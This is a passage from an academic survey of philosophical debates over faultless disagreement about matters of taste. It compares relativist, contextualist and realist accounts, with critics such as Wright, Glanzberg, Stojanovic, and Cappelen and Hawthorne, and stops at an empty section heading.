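As Abe's and Ben's remarks about the sun showed, two people may not disagree even when one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. *Assessment Sensitivity* separates four conditions that someone might have in mind when they say that people disagree:

- Noncotenability: nobody could coherently hold both attitudes at once.
- Preclusion of joint satisfaction: the world cannot satisfy both people's attitudes.
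- Preclusion of joint accuracy: there is no context from which both attitudes are accurate.
- Preclusion of joint reflexive accuracy: the two attitudes cannot each be accurate as assessed from its own holder's context.

The first two conditions apply to likes and wants as well as to beliefs, and either can hold without the other. Ann hates rhubarb and Ben loves it. Nobody could do both, but both will be satisfied if Ben eats Ann's portion. But two children who each want to eat the last slice of cake want the same sort of thing, and one of them will be disappointed.

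For the other two conditions, a belief or assertion is accurate, as assessed from a context, if its content is true as used where the belief or assertion occurs and assessed from that context. The four theories give different verdicts about Ann's belief that rhubarb is not tasty and Ben's belief that it is:

| Theory | Noncotenable beliefs? | Joint accuracy precluded? | Joint reflexive accuracy precluded? |
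|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | no | no | no |
| Non-indexical contextualism | yes | no | no |
| Relativism | yes | yes | no |
| Objectivism | yes | yes | yes |

The contextualist thinks that Ann believes something about her taste and Ben believes something about his, so either of them could accept both beliefs. They still have noncotenable likes and dislikes, but so do people who say "I like it" and "I don't". The non-indexical contextualist thinks that their beliefs contradict each other but are both accurate, no matter who assesses them. The relativist thinks that anyone who assesses the two beliefs will find one inaccurate, but that each is accurate as assessed by the person who holds it. The objectivist thinks that one of them is simply wrong. The table leaves out joint satisfaction because it depends on what Ann and Ben want, whatever "tasty" means. If they have to share one dessert,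 for example, they may be unable to satisfy both of their wishes.

Relativism therefore accounts for more disagreement than either form of contextualism. Andy Egan suggested a simpler account, which treats "Vegemite is tasty" as a proposal that listeners come to think of themselves as people who would enjoy Vegemite. Speakers who contradict each other then make incompatible proposals. MacFarlane (2016), in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, accepts that this is a kind of disagreement but thinks it is too weak. If one person says "suppose that this candidate wins" and another says "no, suppose first that he loses", their proposals are incompatible, but neither makes the other inaccurate. He thinks that people who argue about Vegemite disagree in the stronger way. The same objection applies to Kölbel's and Stephenson's accounts of assertion as a proposal to the group, unless they also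 include accuracy.

### What "faultless" can mean

Whether Ann and Ben's disagreement is faultless depends on what counts as a fault. There are at least four possibilities.

If "faultless" means justified, then any theory allows faultless disagreement. Two careful jurors who reach different verdicts are faultless in this sense, though nobody thinks guilt is a matter of taste.

If it means that both beliefs are true, in the everyday sense of "true", then Williamson's argument about rhubarb already rules it out.

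If faultless disagreement means that both beliefs are accurate, the relativist cannot allow it. The non-indexical contextualist can, but only by giving up the preclusion of joint accuracy.

Finally, "faultless" may mean that neither person has broken the rules for believing and asserting. The relativist can say this of Ann and Ben, because both follow the Reflexive Truth Rule, although their beliefs cannot both be accurate from any one context. The objectivist can't say this, because on that view one of them has asserted something that is untrue as assessed from every context.

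The relativist can therefore accept the Simple Deduction if a mistake is a belief that is untrue as assessed by whoever is following the proof, since Ann and Ben cannot then both be free of mistakes. But if a mistake is a breach of the rules, supposing that rhubarb is disgusting doesn't show that Ben has made one. Kölbel's norm blocks the proof at the same step, but it leaves unclear why Ann and Ben still disagree. MacFarlane adds an account of how Ann should assess Ben's belief.

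### "From where I stand, you are simply mistaken"

Boghossian objects that if Ann finds rhubarb disgusting, she must think Ben mistaken. This objection applies to MacFarlane as well as to Kölbel, and Mark Richard has raised a similar one. Anyone with an opinion about rhubarb is in Ann's position and so cannot consistently say that neither side is mistaken.

MacFarlane, like Kölbel, can accept this argument up to the word "mistaken". Ann must say that Ben's belief is false and, by her taste, inaccurate, but she can add that he would have broken the rules if he had called rhubarb disgusting while enjoying it. Moruzzi, in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, considers whether two people who become relativists mid-argument can coherently say this. In his example, Ann thinks a cappuccino tastes good and Mary thinks it tastes horrible. A relativist convinces them both that "this cappuccino tastes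 good" is true as assessed by Ann and false as assessed by Mary. Moruzzi agrees that Ann doesn't have to withdraw her opinion, because she only has to withdraw what is untrue by her own taste. If she uses "fault" for beliefs that are untrue by their holder's taste, she can say that Mary is not at fault.

An onlooker has more trouble calling a disagreement faultless. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity*, imagines that Tim and Paul disagree about rhubarb, each judging correctly by his own taste, and that an onlooker wants to say that neither is making any kind of mistake. On MacFarlane's theory, the onlooker has to assess both opinions by a single taste, and no single taste agrees with both. Non-indexical contextualism allows the onlooker to say that both speak truly. Wright thinks this view is closer to the popular idea that there is "your truth" and "my truth". MacFarlane doesn't count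 it as relativism, because it assigns each assertion a truth value once and for all.

Moruzzi describes a difficulty for an onlooker who tries not to take sides. Linda is neutral about the cappuccino and thinks that Ann and Mary both have true, justified beliefs. She then seems committed to saying that Ann knows that it tastes good and that Mary knows that it doesn't. Only truths can be known, so Linda has contradicted herself. Moruzzi suggests that the relativist should deny that such a neutral context exists.

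The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who holds that neither Ann nor Ben believes anything false. In terms Wright uses elsewhere, Ann has to find an alethic fault in Ben. She can recognize that he formed his opinion properly, and even that he ought to keep it. That comes closer to Wright's demand for parity than the intuitionist's account does, since Ann can say it while holding her own opinion. But she still can't say that Ben's opinion is as good as hers if a good opinion has to be true.

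### What difference would relative truth make?

Wright also doubts that we know what it would be for people to speak a language in which truth is relative. Speakers with a special word for "correct by that person's taste" could use it to show that they were relativists. But MacFarlane is describing ordinary speakers, whose only word for truth is "true", and Wright asks what in their behavior would show that their claims are assessment-sensitive.

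MacFarlane's answer depends on retraction, but people retract ordinary factual claims too. In another of Wright's examples, two climbers on a misty ridge in the Cuillin, on Skye, see a peak, and one says that it could be the summit. That evening, the climber who said this looks at a map and finds that the summit isn't visible from that part of the ridge. "I was wrong," the climber says. "That peak couldn't have been the summit." The truth of the original claim could be relative, but it could also be that new information has undermined the grounds for making it. Wright argues that retraction would show that truth is relative only if the way people retract made it clear that the original grounds were not misleading at all. He doesn't see how ordinary practice could show this.

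Wright adds that an objectivist also expects people to retract claims they come to think are false. Retraction can therefore support relativism only against contextualism, and MacFarlane needs a separate reason to reject objectivism. Wright takes that reason to be a metaphysical assumption about taste.

MacFarlane argues from how people behave that "tasty" does not stand for an objective property. If someone sees green where we see red, we wonder about the lighting or our eyesight. If someone tastes no salt in a soup that we find salty, we may wonder whether we are ill. But we call food tasty without hesitation when we know that others dislike it, and when we expect our own reactions to change. If we thought "tasty" stood for an objective property, we would have to believe, without any evidence, that our palates were unusually good at detecting it.

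Wright describes an alternative theory, which he calls minimalism. It sets out when people may assert something and what would oblige them to withdraw it, without using any special notion of truth. "This pâté is delicious" and "I like this pâté" are proper to assert in the same circumstances, but different considerations defeat them. Someone who calls the pâté delicious may have to withdraw the claim if they remember that they have just brushed their teeth, or learn that nobody else likes it, or learn how the producers treat the geese. None of this need make them withdraw "I like this pâté". Wright asks what a theory of relative truth would have left to explain if we had a full description of such conditions and an account of their social purpose.

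MacFarlane replies that minimalism and relativism are closely related. Both imply that the two remarks about pâté have the same conditions for assertion but different conditions for retraction, and contextualists and objectivists deny this. But MacFarlane thinks Wright's defeaters may not have this result. If the fact that nobody else likes the pâté is a reason to withdraw the claim, it also looks like a reason not to make it. And he doesn't think people with unusual tastes have to stop calling things delicious.

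His main reply concerns complex sentences, such as "if that's tasty, he'll eat it" and "there are no tasty cookies in that jar". We cannot work out when to assert or retract these from a list of conditions for asserting and retracting "that's tasty". If a theory assigns truth conditions to simple sentences, we can work out the truth conditions of complex ones, and the two rules then determine when to assert and retract them. MacFarlane asks minimalists to show any other way they have of doing this. If they use his method and merely replace the word "true" with another, he thinks the change makes little difference.

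This is a good reason to want a systematic theory, but it doesn't fully answer the question about behavior. The best answer available to MacFarlane combines the two observations. People call things tasty without worrying about rival or future opinions, and when their tastes change they take back what they said, even though they have found no flaw in their earlier grounds. For example, a man who withdraws his praise of fish sticks hasn't learned that he had a cold when he tasted them. If people generally behave this way, there is something for relative truth to explain. If they instead say that their earlier remark was fine at the time, the evidence favors contextualists.

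MacFarlane admits that retraction is hard to test. Asking people whether they were wrong to make a claim doesn't work, because they can retract it without admitting fault. Asking whether the claim was false doesn't work either, because a non-indexical contextualist can say yes. He prefers "Do you stand by your earlier assertion?", though he worries that someone could answer no without retracting anything. Experimenters have since tested whether people's judgments about retraction fit his rule.

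### Disagreement without pressure to revise

Carter's *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* approaches the theory from the debate between conciliationists, whom Carter calls conformists, and non-conformists, who think we may sometimes keep our opinions when our equals disagree with us. Carter argues that in practice disagreement should at least sometimes make it irrational not to revise a belief, but that the disagreements relativists describe never do. Carter concludes that we should doubt whether relativists have preserved disagreement at all.

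The relativist can treat the lack of pressure as a point in favor of the theory. MacFarlane had already used our lack of hesitation about food as evidence against objectivism, and Wright held that a theory of taste should explain, among other things, the right to keep one's opinion. *Why Truth-Relativists Should Be Non-Conformists* (2014), a published response to Carter, makes the same point in its title.

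Relativism also explains why disagreement matters in some disputes about food and not in others. Another person's opinion should make me less confident in mine if it is evidence that mine is inaccurate as assessed from my own context. If a friend who always likes what I like finds the soup bland, I may suspect that I am getting a cold. Ben's enjoyment of rhubarb gives Ann no such evidence, because she knows that their tastes differ. Carter could reply that this explanation relies only on what Ann learns about her own reactions. A contextualist could give the same explanation without appealing to the fact that Ben contradicts her.

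MacFarlane suggested in 2006 that the point of contradicting each other about food is to bring tastes closer together. He imagines a community that lacks words like "delicious" and "funny", where people say only that a food tastes good to them or that a joke amuses them. There would be much less controversy, but people would lose a way of influencing each other. We want friends to enjoy the jokes we tell and to tell jokes that we enjoy. Controversy is uncomfortable, which gives people a motive to end it by coming to share a taste. MacFarlane takes the discomfort to be a basic fact about human psychology, perhaps one with an evolutionary explanation.

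Moruzzi finds this unsatisfactory. MacFarlane had explained assertion in terms of challenges and reasons, but Mary cannot give Ann a reason that counts by Ann's taste. "Don't you notice how bitter it is?" Mary asks, and Ann answers "Exactly!" Moruzzi argues that if the only way to meet a challenge is to change one's taste, exchanging reasons has no point, and two people who understood the theory would stop arguing. He concludes that relativists can explain disputes about taste only if the people involved don't know what their own words mean, which is the kind of error that relativists criticize contextualists for attributing to speakers.

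This goes too far, since Mary may hope to change Ann's taste even if she can't prove her wrong. But she could also try to do this by saying "try it a few more times and you may go off it", which doesn't contradict anything Ann has said. MacFarlane has to show that contradicting people changes their tastes in a way that such an invitation would not, and his only support for this is his suggestion that people dislike being contradicted.

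## Accounts that do without relative truth, 2007 to 2022

Relativists introduce an unfamiliar kind of truth because they think nothing else explains disputes about taste. From 2007 on, a number of philosophers argued that more familiar notions can explain these disputes. Some hold that Ann and Ben often express different propositions when they argue about rhubarb, and explain the apparent disagreement in another way. Others hold that Ann and Ben contradict each other and that one of them is wrong.

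### Glanzberg's hidden experiencer

Lasersohn had tried filling a hidden argument place in "fun" with both speakers, with most of their group and with people in general, and rejected every version. In *Context, Content, and Relativism*, Glanzberg (2007) thinks Lasersohn gave up on this approach too soon, and begins with the word "tall".

"Tall" is a gradable adjective, one that combines with words like "very" and "somewhat". Glanzberg borrows an analysis from the linguist Christopher Kennedy on which "tall" assigns each thing a degree on a scale, in this case a height. "John is taller than Mary" compares two degrees. "John is tall" compares John's degree with a standard that depends on the conversation, so the sentence may be true in a conversation about jockeys and false in one about basketball players.

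"Tasty" is partly like this. A cheeseburger may count as tasty in a conversation about bad bar food but not in one about the best food in California. But tastiness also has to be tastiness for somebody. We say "sushi is tasty to me", while "John is tall to me" sounds wrong. And in "everyone had a fun vacation", the people who had the fun vary from vacation to vacation. Glanzberg doesn't think this evidence is conclusive, but takes it to suggest that "tasty" has a place for an experiencer, the person or group whose experience counts. If E is the experiencer and s gives the standard, then "chili is tasty" is true if and only if

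tasty_E(chili) > s(tasty_E).

"Chili is tasty" means that the quality of chili's flavor for the experiencer, E, is above the standard. E usually includes the speaker, but an adult who can't stand hot dogs may still offer a child "some tasty hot dog".

Suppose John says that chili is tasty and Mary says that it isn't. In an ordinary conversation, the group E and the standard s stay the same from one remark to the next, so Mary denies exactly what John asserts. When they are musing about food in separate rooms, they disagree if both have their circle of friends in mind, but not if each is thinking only of their own palate. If John speaks after a modestly good chili, and Mary speaks after they have gone on to the world's best sushi, they don't disagree, because the standard has risen.

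Glanzberg gives a similar answer to Lasersohn's roller coaster example. John and Mary can have the same group in mind without meaning "fun for all of us" or "fun for most of us". Context determines how the group's experiences combine into a single scale, and they may disagree about how high the ride ranks on it. This part of the proposal is the least satisfying, because if one person was thrilled and the other terrified, it is hard to see what would make one overall degree of fun the right one, and Glanzberg mostly leaves the matter to context. He also accepts that when everything in the formula is the same for both speakers, one of them is mistaken, and he is inclined to reject faultless disagreement as absurd.

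Glanzberg argues against adding a judge by appealing to the history of semantics. Around 1970, Lewis and Richard Montague evaluated sentences at long lists that included a world, a time, a place, a speaker and more. M. J. Cresswell objected that such a list would never be long enough. "They're playing the national anthem" would need a country, "the gods are angry" a religion, and "just fetch your Jim another pint" a record of previous drinks. Most semanticists came to agree that these features help determine which content a sentence expresses, and don't belong in the content's conditions for truth. Glanzberg fears that an argument for a judge would bring the endless list back. A relativist can answer that French and Norwegian speakers don't contradict each other when they name different songs as the national anthem, whereas people do contradict each other about whether chili is tasty. That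 answer makes the case for relativism depend entirely on how people disagree.

### Stojanovic's equivalence argument

Stojanovic (2007), in *Talking about Taste*, argues that Lasersohn's semantics, which uses a judge, and a contextualist semantics, which uses a hidden experiencer, are little more than two notations for one theory. In Lasersohn's semantics, "roller coasters are fun" has one content, which is true with John as judge and false with Mary. In the contextualist semantics, the sentence has a true content with John as the experiencer and a false one with Mary. The two theories give the same truth value for every sentence and every choice of person.

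Pérez-Navarro (2021) finds two claims in this argument. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that the theories agree once we have chosen a person. The second is that contextualists can match any truth values that relativists assign to a sentence in a context. Pérez-Navarro replies that they could do this only by becoming relativists. When the boy calls fish sticks tasty, a contextualist fills the hidden place once, and the boy's remark then keeps its truth value. To get MacFarlane's result, a contextualist would have to fill the place again whenever somebody assesses the remark, and that would be relativism. The reply seems right, and contextualists can accept it. In *Judges, Experiencers, and Taste*, Glanzberg (2022) grants that the difference can look like a choice between writing the person as a subscript or as a superscript, but he thinks a real dispute remains over whether the judge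 can vary independently of the situation in which someone speaks.

Stojanovic also argues that relativists can't explain the disagreement. In *Context and disagreement* (2017), she reports searching the web for "tasty. No, it isn't" and finding no real dispute outside philosophy papers. The same search with "delicious" found one rant against parsley, which she adapts into a dialogue where Kathy calls parsley delicious and Rob says that it isn't. Suppose that both know the relativist's semantics, as competent speakers should. Kathy means her claim to be evaluated by her taste, Rob means his denial to be evaluated by his, and each knows this about the other. They should then see that their claims don't clash and that any remaining quarrel isn't about what is true.

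This is most damaging to Kölbel, who requires only that Kathy's belief be true in her own perspective. MacFarlane can deny that Kathy gets to choose whose taste matters, since on his theory anyone who assesses her claim does so by their own taste. Stojanovic answers that the explanation here comes from MacFarlane's rules for asserting and retracting, and that its core doesn't depend on relativist semantics.

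### Cappelen and Hawthorne's defense of plain truth

Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne attacked relativism in their 2009 book *Relativism and Monadic Truth*. Their view, which they call Simplicity, is that propositions are simply true or false, not true relative to a person or a standard of taste, and that such propositions are what people believe, assert and agree about. They summarize the book and answer its critics in *Précis of Relativism and Monadic Truth*.

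They think that relativists have relied on too few examples. Suppose a waiter says that a party wasn't fun, and the host says that it was. Their sentences look contradictory, but we don't think they disagree, since the waiter was working. Or suppose Jim wakes with a terrible toothache and says "Today won't be fun", while a friend with a birthday says "Today will be fun". The friend wouldn't say "That's false!" on overhearing Jim. A theory that gives "fun" a single content and counts every such pair as a disagreement gets these cases wrong.

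Lasersohn replied that a person may call an event fun because of one aspect of it, so the waiter and the host might be talking about different aspects of the party. Cappelen and Hawthorne ask when this reply applies. Someone may not enjoy a roller coaster because they are its driver, have been riding it all day, get nauseous or are too frightened, and in each case we could say they are talking about a different aspect of the ride. Relativists can't treat every such case that way without losing the disagreements they set out to explain, and Cappelen and Hawthorne see no clear rule for where to stop.

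Cappelen and Hawthorne also think that general sentences like "roller coaster rides are fun" distort our judgments. If we overhear one person get off a ride and mutter "That was fun", and another mutter "That wasn't fun", we are at most weakly inclined to say that they disagree. If someone from one of the tribes where people find kissing disgusting sees a couple kissing and calls it disgusting, we may at first want to say that he is wrong. Cappelen and Hawthorne expect this inclination to fade once we reflect on how much disgust depends on culture and physiology.

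Cappelen and Hawthorne object to MacFarlane with the case of a speaker who dislikes gnocchi and says that Giovanni, who likes it, believes something false. A relativist would say this, but so would a chauvinist, who thinks that tastiness is an objective property and that his own palate detects it. The relativist can add that Giovanni's belief is accurate as assessed by Giovanni. The chauvinist can say the same, meaning only that the belief fits Giovanni's mistaken standards. Either would take back what he said if he came to like gnocchi. MacFarlane's best reply is that a chauvinist needs some reason to trust his own palate over Giovanni's, and ordinary speakers don't look for one. Cappelen and Hawthorne suspect that ordinary people are often naive realists about taste and see a disagreement only while they hold that attitude.

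### One exchange about rhubarb, explained in different ways

Contextualists still have to explain the disputes that do feel like disagreements. Suppose Ben says "This rhubarb is tasty" and Ann answers "No, it isn't". If Ben means that it is tasty to him, and Ann means that it isn't tasty to her, both are right. Yet Ann seems to reject what Ben said. Kölbel objected that her "no" would make no sense as a reply to "I like this rhubarb". *Judge-Specific Sentences about Personal Taste, Indexical Contextualism, and Disagreement* (Zouhar 2022) compares several contextualists who answer that speakers like Ann and Ben communicate more than their sentences strictly mean.

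Dan López de Sa thinks that when Ben calls the rhubarb tasty and Ann denies it, both presuppose that they have the same taste in rhubarb, as a woman who says "my sister called" presupposes that she has a sister. If they did have the same taste, rhubarb that was tasty to Ben would be tasty to Ann too, which she denies. They seem to contradict each other because, on that assumption, they can't both be right, though each is right about their own taste.

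The explanation works well for two people on a first date, who may hope that they like the same things, but less well for a couple who have argued about rhubarb for twenty years. The couple know that their tastes differ, so they can hardly presuppose otherwise, but they still contradict each other.

Julia Zakkou drops the assumption of a shared taste. On her account, Ben also communicates that his standard of taste, the one by which the rhubarb is tasty, is the best one. Ann communicates that the best standard is the one by which it isn't. These claims conflict however well the couple know each other. The account rightly doesn't cover remarks made from somebody else's point of view. A man who calls the cat food delicious because his cat is enjoying it doesn't mean that his cat's standard is the best one.

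Barker and Sundell suggest that Ann and Ben are negotiating over how to use the word "tasty". With "rich", for example, two people may know exactly how much money Sam has and still argue about whether Sam is rich, because they disagree about how much money someone should need to count as rich. Similarly, Ben communicates that "tasty" ought to apply to the rhubarb in the present conversation, and Ann that it ought not to. This matters if they are choosing a dessert for a dinner party, since they will probably serve whatever they agree to call tasty.

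But the Simple Deduction applies to any proposition, including propositions about how to use a word. If Ben believes that "tasty" ought to apply here and Ann believes that it ought not to, the deduction shows that they can't both be free of mistakes. The same holds if they disagree about whether one standard is the best. Zakkou, Barker and Sundell can say that neither Ann nor Ben is wrong about the rhubarb, but they account for the disagreement only by having Ann and Ben contradict each other about another proposition. López de Sa avoids this because on his account the clash depends on a false assumption that both of them make.

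Disagreement between strangers raises a different problem. Suppose Ann and Ben live in different cities, have never heard of each other, and each tastes rhubarb alone. Ben can't be presupposing anything about Ann. If he is recommending a use of "tasty", he is recommending it for his own situation and Ann is recommending one for hers, so their recommendations are compatible. Zakkou's account handles this case better, because if one standard is the best, it is the best in both cities. But it isn't obvious that people communicate that one standard is the best when they are alone.

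Whether this matters depends on whether strangers seem to disagree. Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, think they do. They imagine two experienced food critics who rank the restaurants Noma and Mugaritz in opposite orders. The critics seem to disagree even if they have never spoken, whereas Cappelen and Hawthorne's two riders hardly seem to. One difference is that each rider is commenting on an experience that has just ended, while the critics are ranking restaurants that anyone might visit. Contextualism is more convincing for remarks like the riders' than for rankings.

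Marques and García-Carpintero are contextualists, but they concede that the sense of disagreement over the restaurants doesn't fully go away when we learn that standards of taste vary. They trace it to a practical conflict. People are disposed to coordinate what they eat and value with those around them, perhaps because children once had to learn from their group which foods were safe. This is close to MacFarlane's idea that controversy brings tastes together. The disposition may also help explain why strangers seem to disagree, since it could affect how we see two people who have no need to coordinate.

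Zouhar thinks contextualists should never have accepted that people who say "it tastes good to me" and "it doesn't taste good to me" don't disagree. In one of Zouhar's examples, Cal asks his friends to pick out the cakes they find tasty. Ann says that one of them tastes good to her. Ben says that it doesn't taste good to him and adds, "Sorry, I have to disagree with Ann." This sounds natural, though Ben isn't denying that Ann likes the cake. Shared taste, superiority and word use can't explain the disagreement, because Ben has explicitly limited his claim to himself. Zouhar prefers Jeremy Wyatt's proposal that two people disagree if nobody could coherently have both of their preferences, which applies MacFarlane's noncotenability to preferences. The proposal fits what Ben says, but it also implies that two people disagree when they order different desserts and are pleased for each other.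 Few relativists meant to explain cases like that.

### Iacona's two arguments about wine

Iacona's *Faultless or Disagreement* suggests there may be no faultless disagreement to explain. It proves that no disagreement is faultless, in much the same way as the Simple Deduction, using the principle that if p, anyone who judges that not-p is at fault. People resist the conclusion because some disputes about food seem faultless and some seem to be disagreements, but it doesn't follow that any dispute is both.

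In Iacona's story, two wine connoisseurs spend 100 euros on a bottle of Barolo and another 100 on a Barbaresco. One says the Barolo is better and the other says the Barbaresco is. After repeating themselves a couple of times, they change the subject. Then a friend arrives with 99-cent boxed wine, tastes the Barolo and says it's no better than his own. "Yes, it is!" says one of the connoisseurs, and they argue with him at length, because they believe anyone with enough experience of wine would agree with them.

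Iacona thinks that "better" has a subjective use in the connoisseurs' dispute and an objective use in the argument with the friend. Each connoisseur would happily replace "this is better" with "I prefer this", so neither is at fault, but they aren't disagreeing. In the argument with the friend, "better" means something like better for a normal person, or for anyone in ideal conditions, so the two do disagree, and the friend is probably wrong. If one person speaks subjectively and the other objectively, they have misunderstood each other. Often it isn't clear which use a speaker intends, and the speaker may not have decided. Iacona thinks these unclear cases create the illusion that a dispute can be both faultless and a disagreement.

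Stojanovic had reached a similar conclusion in 2007. Her parsley dialogue can continue in two ways. Kathy may say "all I mean is that to me it is delicious", and Rob may reply "OK, fair enough". Or she may insist that it is delicious to anyone, and Rob may tell her that she is completely wrong. Many arguments about food go like this. But if Kathy means "to anyone", Rob's reaction seems to refute her, and she would be foolish to keep insisting. Stojanovic admits that we still need to know what evidence could settle such a dispute.

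The hardest case for Iacona is Olivia and Felicity. Olivia wouldn't accept "I prefer Matisse" as a paraphrase, because she thinks she could prefer Matisse even if he weren't the better painter. Iacona would have to say that she is speaking objectively and that either she or Felicity is mistaken. Philosophers who understand faultlessness in terms of how people form their beliefs are willing to say this.

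### Wrong without breaking a rule

In *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, Schafer (2011) agrees with Davis, who revived Wright's early position, that one party to such a disagreement believes something false without being at fault. Schafer compares aesthetic judgment with perception. Someone who responds to a painting in a certain way should, other things being equal, form a certain belief about it, just as someone who sees a red patch should normally believe that it is red. If Olivia and Felicity respond differently to Matisse, they can both follow this rule and form opposite beliefs. In *Faultless Moral Disagreement*, Hills (2013) argues that moral realists can accept faultless moral disagreement in the same way.

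Hu (2018), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, tries to say exactly how good a belief must be to count as faultless. If it were enough to be blameless, two people could disagree faultlessly about the location of Los Angeles because an evil demon had deceived one of them. If it were enough also to use a reliable method, one that produces more true beliefs than false ones, two people could disagree faultlessly about whether a room contains 1,000 people or 998. Neither result seems right. Hu therefore requires that both people have what Hu calls optimum justification:

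- they are blameless in holding their beliefs;
- they formed them by a reliable method;
- there is no reason to think that anyone will be able to make the method more reliable.

The people counting the crowd fail the last condition, because they could ask everyone to leave one at a time and sign their name on the way out. Olivia and Felicity may well meet it. They are experts who have thought about the question for years, and it is hard to imagine a better method of comparing the painters.

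Kölbel had asked how a flawless thinker could reach a false belief. Hu replies that a thinker who is flawless in the sense of doing as well as anyone can may still be wrong, and that we have no reason to think Olivia and Felicity are flawless in the stronger sense of using a method that never fails. Kölbel had also suggested that it would be a mistake for either woman to change her mind. Hu partly agrees. Felicity may be unable to put into words what she experiences in front of a Matisse, in which case Olivia can't have all of her evidence, and a method that suits Felicity's experience may be less reliable for Olivia's. But Hu thinks they could swap opinions without fault if they had exactly the same evidence and equally good methods.

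Plato wrote that Socrates, after his conviction, proposed a fine of thirty minas, and Xenophon wrote that he refused to propose any penalty. Two historians might disagree about this because one gives more weight to Plato and the other to Xenophon. Hu thinks that their disagreement may be just as faultless as the one about Matisse, and accepts this as a drawback of the account, since what Socrates said at his trial isn't a matter of taste. Hu suggests that when people say that neither Olivia nor Felicity is wrong, they are confusing this with the thought that it is hard to tell who is. That is plausible for the historians but less plausible for the disagreement about sardines, and Hu doesn't insist on it there. If two people disagree about whether apples are more delicious than bananas, Hu is willing to say that neither believes anything false.

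The requirement of reliability also has a problem. Hu argues that Olivia's and Felicity's methods are reliable because they agree about so much, for example that both painters are better than George W. Bush. But their agreement is evidence of reliability only if there are truths about painting for them to get right. As with Wright's point about the sense of humor, we can check Olivia's judgments only against other people's.

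Marques and García-Carpintero object to Schafer that "tasty" could stand for one property only if people's responses were fairly uniform. Evolution may have given humans some common reactions, but culture and upbringing shape tastes a great deal. They doubt that humans share a single response to something like raw whale blubber at breakfast that the word could pick out.

### Davies on the role of the situation

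Most of these philosophers assume, as relativists do, that faultless disagreement depends on particular words. Davies (2021) rejects this assumption in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*. Davies presents pairs of people who assert and deny the same sentence in different situations. In some situations neither person seems to be at fault, and in others one of them does. Davies concludes that a special kind of context, rather than a special kind of predicate, makes faultless disagreement possible. Glanzberg reports evidence that points the same way: Barker and Kennedy have found a form of faultless disagreement with "tall", a word that doesn't seem to need a judge.

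If Davies is right, neither a judge built into the meaning of "tasty" nor a hidden experiencer can fully explain faultless disagreement. This would also affect Wright's original criterion, which sorts whole areas of discourse. Barton had proposed to tell those areas apart by their vocabulary, but a list of words like "funny" and "delicious" would not show which disputes have to involve a mistake.

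## Wright's later account: taste without a norm of truth, 2017 to 2021

Nearly every account so far assumes that a false belief is defective, then argues that neither Ann nor Ben has one, or that whoever does is not to blame. In his 2021 paper, which he later revised and extended for *Essays on Relativism*, Wright gives up this assumption for matters of basic taste.

By then Wright thought that relativism and his own intuitionist reply each failed to meet at least one of his four demands. On both MacFarlane's theory and the intuitionist reply, Ann must still regard Ben's opinion as faulty. Theories that go by each speaker's own taste fail to preserve the disagreement between them. So does the relativism Wright had tried out at the end of his 2006 paper, a view he also abandoned.

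Wright sees two options left. One is to make truth relative, as relativists do, so that Ann's opinion meets one standard and Ben's meets another. The other is to keep a single truth for both of them but stop treating it as a standard that opinions about taste have to meet.

### "False" without an accusation

The second option builds on the idea from *Truth and Objectivity* that truth is one thin concept, but the property true statements share may vary from one area to another. Wright (2012) calls this view alethic pluralism and thinks the traditional theories of truth confused the concept with the property.

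In 2021 Wright allows that in some areas the property of truth may be as thin as the concept of truth. Someone who calls a historian's claim false is saying that it misrepresents the past. When Ann calls Ben's opinion of rhubarb false, she is only repeating that rhubarb isn't delicious. She doesn't accuse him of missing a fact or of forming his opinion badly. She can therefore think his opinion is false but no worse than her own, which is what parity requires. They still disagree, because Ben affirms the proposition that she denies.

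Wright now objects only to the third line of the Simple Deduction, which in his 2021 version assumes that the disagreement is faultless "so involves no mistake on either side". The "so" is justified only if every mistake is a fault. If a mistake is just a false opinion, the deduction shows only that Ann's and Ben's opinions can't both be true, which was already obvious. To conclude that one of them is at fault, we would also have to assume that something is wrong with holding a false opinion. Wright accepts that assumption for opinions about the tip on a restaurant bill but not for opinions about rhubarb.

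To take this position, Wright had to answer his own earlier argument against deflationism. *Truth and Objectivity* had concluded that truth and justification are separate standards for assertions. The schema for "true" implies that "not-P" is true exactly when "P" is not true, but the same doesn't hold for justification. Someone who hasn't tasted a dish has no grounds for calling it delicious, but that doesn't entitle them to say that it isn't. A forecast of rain may also be fully justified on Monday and turn out false on Tuesday.

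Wright now rejects the last step. Besides needing grounds for what they assert, speakers must follow other rules, but these may only cover when to deny a claim, stay neutral or take something back. "True" would then behave differently from "justified" without adding a standard of its own. Price thinks the old argument was invalid but its conclusion was right. He argues that we could invent a new word that obeys an exactly parallel schema, and nobody would feel bound by it. He infers that the force of "true" comes from something other than the schema, and believes that "true" has this force in disputes about taste too.

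### "Sushi is delicious" and "I find sushi delicious"

If truth is this thin, stating when "sushi is delicious" is true does little to explain what it means. Wright relies instead on the minimalism he had set against MacFarlane's theory in 2016, with its rules for making and withdrawing claims. He draws on *Talking with Vultures* (Ferrari and Wright 2017), a critical discussion of Cappelen and Hawthorne's book.

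They compare claims like "sushi is delicious" and "the party is going to be fun" with reports like "I find sushi delicious" and "I'm going to enjoy the party". A speaker's own reaction is enough to justify either, but the claims are stronger than the reports. On the Coney Island Cyclone, a roller coaster, John tells his companions that the ride is terrific fun. When he sees their frozen, grey faces, he retreats to "Well, I am enjoying it, anyway." The stronger claim often also implies that the thing deserves the reaction. For example, children have to learn that there are things they shouldn't find funny, as well as things they shouldn't laugh at.

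A contextualist could explain the extra strength by saying that "sushi is delicious" means that some group reliably enjoys sushi in normal conditions. Ferrari and Wright reply that two diners would then disagree only if they had the same group and conditions in mind, and most diners haven't thought about either. A person who laughed at a joke would also need evidence about other people before calling it funny, but their own laughter seems to be enough.

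Ferrari and Wright also propose a test, which they call Forked Tongue. If the content of a word depends on who is speaking, one person should be able to give opposite answers to the same question from two people. A head waiter can tell a caller that there is an excellent Italian restaurant two minutes away, then tell a customer in front of him that there isn't, because the caller is in another part of town. Suppose that Wright, who has never tried sushi, asks the waiter whether the sushi is delicious, and the waiter says that it isn't. When Ferrari, a regular who loves it, protests, the waiter says that he was only answering Wright. This is a very strange way to tell Wright that he probably won't like it. The example is good evidence that "delicious" doesn't just mean "delicious to whoever is asking". It is weaker evidence against Glanzberg, who could say that the two diners are in one conversation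 and so have the same group in mind.

### Four defeaters

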